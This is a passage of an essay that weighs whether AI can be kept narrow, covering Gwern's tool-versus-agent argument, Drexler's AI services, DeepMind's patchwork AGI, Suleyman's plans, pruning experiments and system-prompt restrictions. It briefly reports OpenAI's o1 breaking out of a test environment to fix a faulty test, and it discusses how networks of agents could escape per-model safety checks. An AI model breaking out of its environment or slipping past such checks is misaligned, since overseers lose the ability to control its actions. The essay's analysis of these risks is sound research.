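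The writer Gwern Branwen makes a related argument about autonomy in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He was responding to Holden Karnofsky, who had suggested that even very capable AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driving to a person. This is a stricter idea of a tool than Aguirre's, which can include a driverless car. Gwern argues that agents will beat Karnofsky's kind of tool commercially and will also be more intelligent.

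His reason is that an AI can learn better when it chooses which examples to study, how long to think about each part of a problem, and which experiment to run next. Suppose a drug becomes toxic above some unknown dose, and a program must locate that dose to within a thousandth of the possible range. It would need roughly a thousand tests if it picked doses at random, but about ten if it always picked the dose halfway between the highest one found to be safe and the lowest one found to be toxic. In simple problems like this, the number of tests needed to get the error down to *ε* grows in proportion to 1/*ε* for random examples but only to log(1/*ε*) for chosen ones.

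AlphaGo is Gwern's best practical example. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it could explore positions that no human game had contained. Expert data in other fields have similar gaps, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and so leave no record of their consequences.

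Gwern adds that an agent can always act as a tool by giving its answer and taking no other action, so the best agent should never be worse than the best tool. He notes that for this to hold, the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is pointless and enough time to benefit from what it learns by exploring. These conditions are easy to meet in Go but hard in medicine, where a program can't try a thousand doses on patients. Even in medicine, statisticians have found that a trial that adjusts as results come in can often finish with a fraction of the usual number of participants.

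Language models are the best counterexample, because they gain most of their knowledge during pretraining, when they make no choices about what to read next. Gwern replies that predicting what people wrote means imitating agents, and he was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate one. This explains why developers find it easy to turn such models into agents, but it doesn't show that the models needed autonomy to learn so much.

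None of this requires general ability. AlphaGo chose its own moves and practice games but never learned anything except Go. The dose-finding program would be even narrower. Gwern's argument is therefore a problem for anyone who wants to keep AI passive, but not for Yampolskiy, who accepts a superhuman system that does one job. Even the autonomy can be limited, since a program can choose its own practice games without being able to act outside them.

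Two related arguments connect autonomy with breadth. *Tools want to become agents* considers an AI that must find the best plan for achieving some goal with its owner's resources. One of those resources is the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. This could happen with a system that plans across many fields, but not with a protein predictor, which doesn't produce plans. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that AI becomes more driven as developers train it to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix a faulty test. But o1 was a general-purpose model, so the incident is weak evidence of how training would affect a narrow one.

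If Gwern's claim is right, systems that choose their own data or experiments will beat passive ones wherever trying things is easy and results come back quickly. The claim would lose support if passive predictors kept matching them in such fields. It doesn't imply that a chess or chemistry agent will pick up unrelated skills, and if one did, that would be evidence for Yudkowsky's argument.

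## Two middle views: many specialised services, and powerful AI confined to one field

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2019 that a large enough collection of specialised systems could together give people everything they want from AGI. In 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested building AI that is far better than people, but mainly within chosen fields, above all medicine. Both want more from AI than Yampolskiy, who would stop at separate systems that each solve one problem.

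### General ability without a general agent

People who study superintelligence have often imagined it as a mind pursuing goals. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, started instead from what AI companies were selling, mostly services such as translation, image recognition and internet search. The entry *AI Services (CAIS)* on the forum LessWrong defines a service in Drexler's sense as a system that delivers bounded results for some task with limited resources and time. For example, a translation service takes in a document, returns it in another language and stops.

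Drexler's model, comprehensive AI services, includes services that build new services, because no fixed list would cover everything people want. He argued that if AI can gradually take over human tasks, it can gradually take over AI research, which consists of such tasks. When he wrote, programs were already searching for better network designs, although people still had to define the range of designs to search.

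Suppose a museum wants software that dates pottery from photographs, and nobody sells any. One service interprets the request and prompts the museum to specify how precise the dates must be. A second proposes a design, a third trains and tests the software on pots of known age, and a fourth monitors it for errors once curators start using it. The finished program can only date pots. A week later, the same four services could produce a program that plans bus routes. No single product is general, but the services together can acquire almost any skill someone asks for. Drexler equates general intelligence with this ability to develop new capabilities.

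The pottery program's developers collect its mistakes, build a better version and test it before release, rather than having the program retrain itself at the museum. Drexler thinks AI could improve very quickly this way, with AI services speeding up the work of building AI services and no single system rewriting itself. He also thinks companies would have little reason to build a self-modifying agent, because anyone who can order whatever service they need would gain little from a less stable product that does the same things.

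Drexler's collection of services would still have the abilities of AGI. His proposal only avoids putting them all into one agent. Aguirre, who tolerates general systems made of separate parts, could probably accept that, but a strict supporter of narrow AI might not.

The services may also be less narrow than they look. Drexler's favourite example, a superhuman translator, might need deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, because people write about all of them. He argues that if developers optimise the translator for both quality and efficiency, it will use that knowledge only to translate. This is plausible, but a developer could probably fine-tune the translator for other work quite easily, which nobody could do with AlphaFold.

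### Objections to the services model

Richard Ngo, commenting on the model in 2019, objected that many complex tasks do not split neatly into separate subtasks. A novelist who changes the ending may have to change the first chapter, and a chief executive's decision about prices affects hiring, advertising and debt. Drexler answers that coordination can itself be a service, and that design engineers already divide large problems into small ones. This works well for an aircraft, because separate teams can design the wings and the engines to agreed specifications. It works less well for running a company, because the coordinator has to understand a bit of everything, so the services model still needs something general in that role.

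General-purpose language models caused another problem. Someone reading Drexler in 2019 could picture a separate network for each job, trained from scratch. Developers now often adapt one general-purpose model to many jobs. Drexler can reply that he defined services by what they do and left open how developers build them, so a thousand services could share one model. His forecast could then still hold, but this design gives up some of the safety. If the museum's pottery program is a general-purpose model with instructions to discuss only pots, its limits are much easier to remove than those of a network trained only for that job.

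Rohin Shah's 2019 summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, presents Drexler's model partly as a claim that superhuman services will arrive before any single general agent. People might still build the agent later. A customer who wants translation has no use for it, but someone who wants an AI system to make money with almost no supervision does. Drexler seems to have underestimated that kind of demand. However, many of the agents that companies now sell still count as services in his sense. A software agent that fixes a bug and stops has done a bounded task, even if the task took all day. His view would be harder to defend if customers moved to agents with open-ended goals.

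Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, accepted that services might be easier to control than agents but worried about people misusing them. Drexler had already listed that danger, along with addictive products and the possibility that services would help someone build a dangerous AGI agent. Drexler claimed only that the model would reduce the problem of controlling AGI, and he left for further study how to stop a collection of services from starting to behave like an agent.

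### When narrow systems join together

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper that cites Drexler as a forerunner, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that AGI could arise from such a collection without anyone setting out to build it. They call the result patchwork AGI, a network of agents that are each well short of AGI but whose combined skills cover what people can do. Most safety methods examine one model at a time, so developers could test every agent, correctly find each one limited, and still miss what the agents can do together.

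They expect companies to create these networks to save money. The most advanced model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialist might still cost slightly less. Companies then need software that sends each task to the right specialist. Shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, already let agents find and use tools. The network grows faster as agents become easier to connect.

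The paper's example is a financial report that none of four agents could produce alone. Agent A, the coordinator, asks Agent B to search for a company's filings and news about its market. Agent C extracts the important figures from the filings. Suppose the profits are $100 million, $120 million, $138 million and $152 million over four years. Agent D writes and runs a short program that calculates annual growth of 20%, then 15%, then about 10%. Agent A uses these rates to write that profits are still rising, but more slowly each year.

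To find out which part is general, imagine replacing A with a fixed script that always calls B, C and D in the same order and pastes their results into a template. The system can still produce financial reports, but nothing else. Now put a language model in A's place, and give it access to a protein predictor, a route planner and a contract checker as well. The system can handle requests that nobody planned for. The specialists supply much of the skill, but most of the breadth comes from A, which has to understand the request, divide it up, choose a specialist for each part, and notice if C has confused thousands with millions. (D is a borderline case, because an agent that can write any program is hardly narrow.)

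This makes it doubtful that truly narrow programs would add up to AGI without a general-purpose model among them. Tomašev and colleagues describe the members of a patchwork as "sub-AGI", which includes ordinary chatbots as well as specialists. They compare the network to companies and markets, but those are made up of people, who are already general. They do think a patchwork could form without a coordinator if agents found one another through directories or bought skills in a market. Each agent would then have to describe what it lacked and judge the offers it received, so all of them would need some of A's breadth.

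A rule against AGI that applied only to individual models would leave all the components of a patchwork AGI on sale. Banning every general-purpose model would remove the systems most likely to coordinate those components.

A patchwork might also include people. The agents could set the goals and hire human experts for small, specialised jobs or for physical work, which would reverse the roles in Tool AI by making people the tools. Tomašev and colleagues would still count this as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

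A network of agents might become generally intelligent without anyone noticing. The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduced a better coordinator. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects, and for clusters of agents that keep working together. They would also run agents in markets cut off from the open internet and real financial systems, and have people check outputs before they affect anything outside. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a paper on economies of AI agents, likewise argues that checking each agent separately is not enough when agents delegate work and combine their skills.

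Patchwork AGI is still a hypothesis. Tomašev and colleagues support it with arguments and analogies but report no experiment in which a network became general. One of their arguments has weakened. They pointed out that most models struggled with software tasks that would take a person more than three hours, but newer agents can handle much longer ones, and more capable single models reduce the need for a patchwork. Their argument about cost has held up better, and Microsoft has since provided some evidence for it.

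### Suleyman's plan for powerful AI in one field

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind before moving to Microsoft. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), he shared Yampolskiy's worry that people would have to contain a self-improving superintelligence forever. He added that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to succeed at this, and that he had met nobody with a reassuring explanation of how they could.

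His alternative was "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", with real limits on their autonomy. He expected a series of domain-specific superintelligences to be easier to control and to deliver almost all the benefits of AI. He thought the world needed one most in medicine. He predicted that it would arrive within a few years, and cited a Microsoft diagnostic system as a sign of progress. He also hoped that AI would help make clean energy plentiful.

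But the first application on Suleyman's list was an AI companion for everyone, which would help people learn, get things done and feel supported. Such a companion can't be narrow, because a student might ask it about fractions and then about a quarrel with a friend. So the plan included a general system from the start, and when he said "tend towards", he wasn't promising to build only specialists. He also admitted that developers of less safe systems might move faster, and thought companies and governments would have to coordinate to solve this.

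### What Microsoft has released since

In June 2026, Suleyman announced seven models that Microsoft AI had developed itself (*Building a hill-climbing machine*, 2026). The company released seven more in November (Microsoft AI, *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*, 2026). The table covers the main types and a health model that Microsoft is developing with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group.

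| Model | What it does | How narrow it is |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Mathematics, coding and a wide range of office work | General-purpose |
| MAI Code 2 | Writes and edits software | One field, with uses in many others |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | Helps defend software against attack | One field |
| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | Turns speech into text in 43 languages | One task, on any subject |
| MAI-Image-2.5 | Creates and edits pictures | A few related tasks, on any subject |
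| Mayo Clinic model | Clinical reasoning, including diagnosis and treatment planning | One field, but very broad within it |

Several of these are specialists, but the flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, is not. Microsoft's catalogue entry *MAI Thinking 1* describes the training material as a "general-purpose text corpus" that includes code, academic writing, mathematics and books. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) reports that the model scored 97% on a 2025 mathematics competition and says the company hopes its abilities will generalise to other domains. Suleyman, quoted in The AI Economy's *Microsoft's MAI Slate Just Became a Real Portfolio*, called that competition the key measure of the model's "general-purpose reasoning abilities". Yet Microsoft presents the model as a step towards humanist superintelligence.

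The coding models are also hard to class as narrow. In an interview with Fortune, reported by Herrera (2026) in *Microsoft AI chief*, Suleyman said, "If you can write code, you can create all kinds of applications and systems." Microsoft also advertised the November models as cheap enough for customers to run agents around the clock, which fits poorly with a plan for limited autonomy. gen-ai.news' *Microsoft Launches MAI Image 2.7 Among Seven In-House Models at Ignite* (2026) interpreted the range of models as an attempt to cover everything a business needs to run AI agents without outside suppliers. If so, Microsoft is assembling the components of a patchwork, although nothing indicates that the result is close to AGI.

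The health model most closely matches Suleyman's original plan. Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic say that it will reason about patients at a level that general-purpose systems cannot match. The hospital will own the model and use it first in its own clinics. The model will combine the hospital's de-identified patient data with what Suleyman calls Microsoft's "foundational AI capabilities". That phrase suggests, but does not confirm, that the model starts from a general-purpose one.

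Microsoft's prices support the argument that specialists are cheaper. By its figures, MAI Cyber 2 Flash does better than GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity test for less than 2% of the cost per task. A model that Microsoft tuned for Excel, its spreadsheet program, matches OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and is up to ten times more efficient. A company can have good commercial reasons to sell specialists, but Microsoft sells them alongside a general model and encourages customers to adapt its models into specialists for their own work.

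Suleyman's description of the goal has changed too. His June 2026 definition of humanist superintelligence no longer mentioned specific domains. He defined it as advanced AI that serves people without replacing them and remains a tool under their control. In September Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models, which will guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code concentrates on keeping people in control, and Herrera reported that it sets out constraints and a chain of command. Suleyman also called on AI companies to tell responsible outsiders how capable their models are.

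Suleyman's latest comments are even further from a plan for specialists. Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'*, reported on an interview with him at a conference on 7 December. Suleyman expected models to outperform people at "many, if not most" digital office tasks, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028. He thought they would become excellent planners and decision-makers, and for that reason called safety and containment the only thing that matters. He said Microsoft was deliberately staying two or three months behind the most advanced models because of the high cost of being at the front. The delay is a sensible way to save money, but it does not help keep AI narrow.

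Suleyman had expected domain-specific systems to be easier to control, but within seven months his company was selling a general-purpose model under the same slogan. Calling this a broken promise would be unfair, because he left himself room in 2025 and still insists on human control. It is some evidence that a company's stated vision is not enough to keep it to narrow AI. But this is only one company, and its reasons are unclear. Microsoft may have needed a general model to build good specialist ones, or it may have wanted to depend less on OpenAI. A better test would be a company that published a list of fields, promised to build nothing outside them, and then saw a rival earn money from a general model.

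### Where each view puts the boundary

A hospital assistant might run on a general-purpose model and call a dose calculator and a scheduling agent. Yampolskiy would object to the assistant however well it behaved, because he puts the boundary around the model, and the model could do unrelated work. Drexler puts the boundary around each service, so he could accept the assistant if its tasks had clear limits and its developers tested every new version before release. Tomašev and colleagues look at the whole organisation of models, so they would also want to know which outside agents the assistant could reach and what the group could do together.

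Suleyman's 2025 plan set the boundary by field of use, so the assistant would be acceptable as long as it was used only for medicine. Under his more recent statements, it could work in any field as long as people stayed in charge. Of all these boundaries, the field of use is the easiest for a company to change, because the same assistant could serve law firms once it had new instructions and a database of court cases.

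## Whether a strong specialist can be built without a general model

Limits in the model itself are the hardest to undo, but they help only if developers can build strong models that have them. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observed that the best system in any particular field was usually a general one. The leading models in mathematics and coding also knew about Roman history and home cooking, and most specialists were fine-tuned general models. They investigated whether developers work this way out of convenience or necessity. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre runs, so hostility to narrow AI is unlikely to explain the findings that count against it.

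A developer can build a specialist model by training it only on its own field, or by training a general model and extracting the specialist from it. Michaud and colleagues tested both approaches.

### Learning a hard skill through easier ones

The experiments on training from scratch used a puzzle about parity. The parity of a string of ones and zeros is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 if it contains an even number. Anyone who can find the parity of four digits can also find the parity of sixteen, by splitting them into four groups, finding the parity of each group, and then finding the parity of the four results. For example, the groups 1011, 0110, 1000 and 1111 contain three, two, one and four ones, so their parities are 1, 0, 1 and 0. Those results contain two ones, so the parity of the whole string is 0.

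Without that intermediate step, the sixteen-digit task is very hard to learn from examples. Changing any one digit flips the answer, so a network that uses only fifteen of the digits does no better than chance, and its score doesn't improve as it gets closer to the solution. Michaud and colleagues also scattered the sixteen digits among 64, so the network had to work out which ones mattered. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four.

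Each example had sixteen digits in four groups of four, and a switch for each group. If one switch was on, the correct answer was the parity of that group's four digits. If all four were on, it was the parity of all sixteen. Forty small networks, each with a different random start, trained on an equal mixture of the four easy tasks and the combined one. Within two billion examples, 27 had learned the combined task, usually in the first 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on the combined task alone for two billion examples, and none learned it.

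Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks computed the four small parities in their first layer of neurons and combined them in the second. As this explanation predicts, networks with only one layer did worse. Of these, 19 of 40 learned the combined task, and they took much longer. Widening the single layer until the network was as large as the two-layer version didn't help (16 of 40). But single-layer networks still learned faster from the mixture than from the combined task alone, so the easier tasks must also have helped in some other way.

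This is good evidence that a narrow skill can require broad training, but the puzzle has exactly the kind of structure that would make broad training necessary. The study calls the task "fairly contrived" and leaves open how strong the effect is in real work. It also points out that developers in many fields train specialists only on data from their own field. It gives the example of self-driving cars, which don't need to learn from a broad collection of text as chatbots do.

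The "broad" training in this experiment also covered very little. The extra tasks were exactly the components of the combined task, and nobody tested whether unrelated puzzles would have helped. Similarly, a chemistry model may need to learn arithmetic and some physics before it can make progress, but it probably doesn't need case law. A developer who knew every prerequisite of a skill could train a model on only those and the skill itself. The model would be able to do somewhat more than its job requires, but it would still be far from general.

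But developers seldom have such a list of prerequisites. Predicting a protein's shape may require few of them, while running a research programme may require much of what an educated person knows. Training on everything is expensive, but it covers the prerequisites without anyone having to identify them.

### Cutting a specialist out of a general model

If a skill needs broad training, a developer could still train one general model and extract small specialists from it. Pruning deletes parts of a trained network, usually followed by further training to repair the damage. Distillation trains a new, smaller network to imitate the large one's outputs. The small network can learn more from these outputs than from correct answers alone, because they include the probability the large network assigned to each wrong answer. For example, if the large network gives a badly written 4 some probability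 of being a 9, the small network learns something about both digits.

Pruning is harder when skills share neurons, as they often did in the parity networks. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks, then deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the first family. A little more training often restored some of the second. How much the two families overlapped depended on the network's random starting weights. Adding a training penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero separated the families in these tiny networks, but permanently removing a skill from a large model is much harder.

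The study then used a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the even digits as the narrow task. The general network had two layers of 1,200 neurons and read 98.7% of all digits correctly. Every method had to produce a smaller network that was at least 97% accurate on even digits. For a given number of training images, pruning gave smaller networks than either distillation or training from scratch. Only pruning could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 neurons.

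Michaud and colleagues ran a more realistic test on language models, with predicting Python code as the narrow task. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general-purpose model from Meta with about a billion weights, and trained what remained on Python. For comparison, they trained some new networks on Python from scratch and others to imitate the larger Llama-3.1-8B. The pruned model did much better than either kind of new network of the same size trained with the same amount of Python data.

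However, Meta had already trained the model on an enormous amount of text, and the comparison counts only the Python used after pruning. So the result is useful to someone who already has a general model, but it doesn't show that general training is the most efficient way to build a Python specialist when no general model exists yet.

Deleting the parts of Llama that seemed least important for Python initially gave a better model than deleting parts at random, but after further training the two models were about equally good. This suggests that Llama has no separate block of Python neurons, or at least none that a fairly simple method can find.

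Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure what else the pruned digit-reader and the pruned Llama could still do. Those other abilities may not matter to a company that wants a cheap coding model, but they are the main concern for someone who wants narrow AI for safety. For that purpose, the pruning tests on Llama show only that a model can become smaller and stay good at Python. This approach also requires somebody to build the general model first. Aguirre could accept that, since he would permit some general models, but a ban on all general models would rule it out.

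### How specialists compare with general models

Results from real systems are more mixed than those from the laboratory tests. *Calpha* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares programs that predict protein structures with leading chatbots. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) gives the safety record of Waymo's driverless cars, and *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* (Vanhoucke) describes EMMA, a research driving model that Waymo based on Google's general-purpose model Gemini. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) covers AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better solutions to problems a computer can score. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analyses OpenAI's mass release of mathematical results. The coding score comes from *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026).

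| Field | Specialist | General-purpose model | Does the specialist rest on a general model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | OpenDDE 0.938, ESMFold 0.869, out of 1 (November 2026) | Four leading chatbots without tools: 0.147 to 0.224 (November 2026) | No |
| Driving | Waymo: 82% to 92% fewer crashes of three serious kinds than human drivers (to December 2025) | EMMA, adapted from Gemini: competitive on academic tests (2024) | Partly |
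| Mathematics | AlphaEvolve: beat the best known solution on 23 of 67 problems and matched it on 36 (2025) | OpenAI's internal model: 372 results from about 4,000 open problems (October 2026) | Yes |
| Coding | OpenAI's Codex series | Best model of any kind on MirrorCode: 56% (July 2026) | Yes |

Only the protein row uses the same measure for both kinds of system. The chatbots were tested on 180 proteins and the specialists on 334, but the gap in scores is far too large for that difference to explain. The measure runs from 0 to 1, and a score above about 0.5 usually means the overall shape is right. A random walk, which places each part of the chain in a random direction from the last, scored about 0.14, so the chatbots barely beat chance. They could have called a folding program as a tool, but then the specialist would have done the folding.

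Liu and colleagues also tested whether a general model could improve a specialist. Their system, Calpha, passes information about a protein through Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose language model, before a specialised network predicts the structure. It scored 0.808 on the 334 proteins, while a version that skipped the language model scored 0.822. Calpha did clearly worse on long proteins. The two versions also differed in their training, so the language model may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, Liu and colleagues found no comparison in which using the language model this way made structure prediction more accurate.

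The specialists' success depends heavily on data that biologists have collected. OpenDDE's score falls from 0.938 to 0.438 when it receives only the sequence of the protein in question, without those of related proteins. Weather forecasting also has plenty of measurements to draw on. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts trained its AI forecasting model on records of past weather and has run it alongside its physics-based model since February 2025. A field without decades of careful records may not be able to produce specialists this strong.

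Coding is close to the opposite case. MirrorCode requires an AI system to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long, and the system may work alone for weeks. Specialist coding models exist, but developers still usually make them by fine-tuning general models. OpenAI made the original Codex this way, by fine-tuning a GPT model on public code. General knowledge is useful in coding because writing payroll software, for example, requires some understanding of payrolls. A model with information only about programming languages would need someone else to supply that knowledge.

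### What drives a driverless car

Michaud and colleagues gave driving as an example of a skill that needs no broad text, but Waymo's cars have since made it a less clear example. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the underlying model has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines what the cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) detect, so that the car can react quickly. The slow part is a vision-language model, which handles both images and text. Waymo trained it using Gemini and then fine-tuned it on driving.

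The slow part is for scenes that driving data rarely contain. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lanes around it may be clear, but a sensible driver would turn round or take another route. The vision-language model can recognise this and send a signal to the rest of the system. Another component uses the output of both parts to predict what other road users will do and plot a path.

Waymo's full models are too large to run in a car, so the company distils them into smaller ones that can. It is doing commercially what Michaud and colleagues tried on a small scale, transferring capabilities from large models into compact ones with a single task. Distillation was the method that did worse in their tests. A separate safety layer in the car checks every path the driving model generates.

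Waymo uses vision-language models only to give its driving system "hints". Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that these models are good at interpreting scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, but too slow for real-time control and poor at judging space. Waymo has also replaced many small programs, such as one for spotting pedestrians and another for traffic lights, with fewer, larger models that learn more from data. This change fits Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", but the resulting system still only drives.

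Developers also use general-purpose technology to train specialist systems. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator in which its driving system can practise. Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026) reported that the simulator was adapted from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates virtual worlds. The simulator can produce conditions that cars seldom or never encounter, such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge.

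It is hard to tell how much all this helps the cars drive. Waymo was already carrying the public in Phoenix without drivers in 2020, three years before Google released Gemini, so driving a car doesn't require a general model. My guess is that Gemini matters mainly for rare events, which a company that drives millions of miles a week will still meet often.

 A ban on general models would probably leave driverless cars on the road, though perhaps in fewer places.

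### Which models proved the theorems

In mathematics, general models have overtaken specialist ones. DeepMind built its earlier system AlphaGeometry specifically for mathematics, but OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model to reach gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to The Decoder. The publication quoted an OpenAI researcher as saying that the result did not come from "narrow, task-specific methodology".

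MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem* noted that a May 2026 proof about the unit distance problem also came from a general-purpose model and not a specialised theorem prover. The problem concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed for decades that arrangements resembling a square grid were the best possible, but OpenAI's model found a family of arrangements that gives more such pairs.

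The models behind the biggest proofs are unreleased, which makes them harder to classify. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that the Riemann proof came from internal versions of Claude, a general-purpose model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. Whether they could had been an open question for roughly 90 years. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in a post of the same title, agents running on an internal model found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to put it into a form that a computer could check.

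OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the 372 results of October to an "internal frontier model". That model is very probably general too, because OpenAI plans to release it and describes testing its internal models on other sciences as well as mathematics. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the results solve their problem fully and another 27% settle special cases. They also report that 42% of all the results come with a complete computer-checkable proof.

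Even the specialist systems in this field mostly depend on general models. AlphaEvolve relies on a language model to propose solutions, and a mathematician who used it told Quanta Magazine that encouragement such as "You can do this" seemed to improve its work. Michaud and colleagues cite DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which writes formal proofs, as an example of a fine-tuned general model.

None of this proves that mathematics needs breadth. A specialist built with a small fraction of what the richest laboratories spend on general models would probably do worse than those models even if breadth were useless. A program can also generate and check its own mathematical examples, so mathematics is one of the better fields for trying a large specialist trained from scratch.

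### Why benchmark scores rise together

If one underlying ability explained performance in every field, a specialist would need that ability too and would be hard to keep narrow. Scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, seem to support the idea of a shared ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between two rankings was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones.

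Psychologists see this pattern in people, whose scores on different mental tests tend to rise together. Charles Spearman called the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) points out that general intelligence in this sense refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. Krakauer treated AI models like people taking a set of tests and found strong positive correlations between scores on 14 benchmarks across 39 models from 2019 to 2025.

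Epoch AI uses the pattern to rate models on a single scale, with a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model gets a number for its capability and each benchmark gets one for its difficulty, just as some chess websites rate both players and puzzles. If a model's number equals a benchmark's, the model should score about halfway between the lowest and highest possible marks.

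Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. The best sum accounted for about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second best, which barely stood out from random noise, was highest for models that were good at agent tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, which is why the title calls it "Claudiness".

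Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce these numbers. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Claude's profile is some evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if skills carried over easily.

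The correlations are weaker evidence about narrow AI than they appear. Epoch AI cautions that they are higher when the models span several years, because a newer model beats a much older one at almost anything. The analysis of common factors also included only models with scores on at least eight benchmarks, which excludes specialists like AlphaFold. Even if general models that are good at one task tend to be good at others, that doesn't show that a specialist needs those other abilities.

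Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task that developers have not trained them for. The protein comparison comes close to such a test. Chatbots that lead on the usual benchmarks did hardly better than chance when they had to write out a protein's coordinates. That result favours the contingent world, though writing out hundreds of coordinates is an awkward way to test a chatbot's knowledge of proteins.

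### Many separate skills or one shared method

Michaud and colleagues end by asking what makes general models general. If a model has learned a huge collection of separate mechanisms, each for its own kind of task, a developer should be able to move the ones for chemistry into a small model and leave the rest behind. If intelligence is better understood as a single algorithm that the model applies to everything, a strong chemistry model would need the whole algorithm, and it might be difficult to make one that was as good as a general model but still narrow. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about much the same question in 2021, mostly without experiments.

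One way to look for shared mechanisms is to train a general model on proteins, and the results so far conflict. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen for Calpha, its accuracy on 350 questions from a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 77.4% to 70.3%. But in *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2026), Liu, Shi and colleagues trained the same model on questions about the structures of 1,000 proteins, such as whether two parts of a chain touch. Its average score on ten benchmarks that did not involve folding rose from 45.09% to 48.33%, with gains on all ten.

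The gains seem to come from the structures themselves. When the researchers shuffled the answers, the average fell slightly, and when they replaced the real structures with a random one, the average rose by less than a point. The biggest improvements were on hard questions about networks of connected points (6.8 points) and on visual puzzles about space (6.1 points), and both have something in common with working out how a chain folds. A similar experiment on Google's Gemma model made no difference.

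The results of the two experiments may be compatible. For Calpha, the researchers retrained every weight in the language model, which can easily damage older skills. In the other experiment, they left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of new ones. A gain of three points is also much smaller than one would expect if folding proteins and answering general questions relied on the same method.

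This evidence better fits a position between the two extremes, in which skills may share building blocks, as the parity tasks did, without all depending on one algorithm. Keeping track of how things connect in space, for example, could help with proteins and puzzles but not with contract law. A specialist would then need whichever blocks its field requires. That set seems to be small for predicting a protein's shape. It is still unknown how large it would be for inventing a drug, or how many of the same blocks would also help a system deceive people or run a company.

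## Whether a restricted general model stays restricted

Outside a few fields such as protein structure, the best specialized AI models usually start as general models, so their narrowness depends on added restrictions. A developer can instruct a model to stay on one subject, control who may use it, retrain it, try to erase part of what it knows, or leave a subject out of its training data. As a rule, the less a restriction changes the model's weights, the easier it is to undo.

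### Instructions and refusals

The easiest restriction to apply is a system prompt, a standing instruction that the provider places before every conversation. It leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) noted that some shopping chatbots also gave coding advice, and tested how well developers could confine models with seven or eight billion weights to chosen tasks. The models had to do the permitted tasks and refuse all other requests, including kinds their training had not covered.

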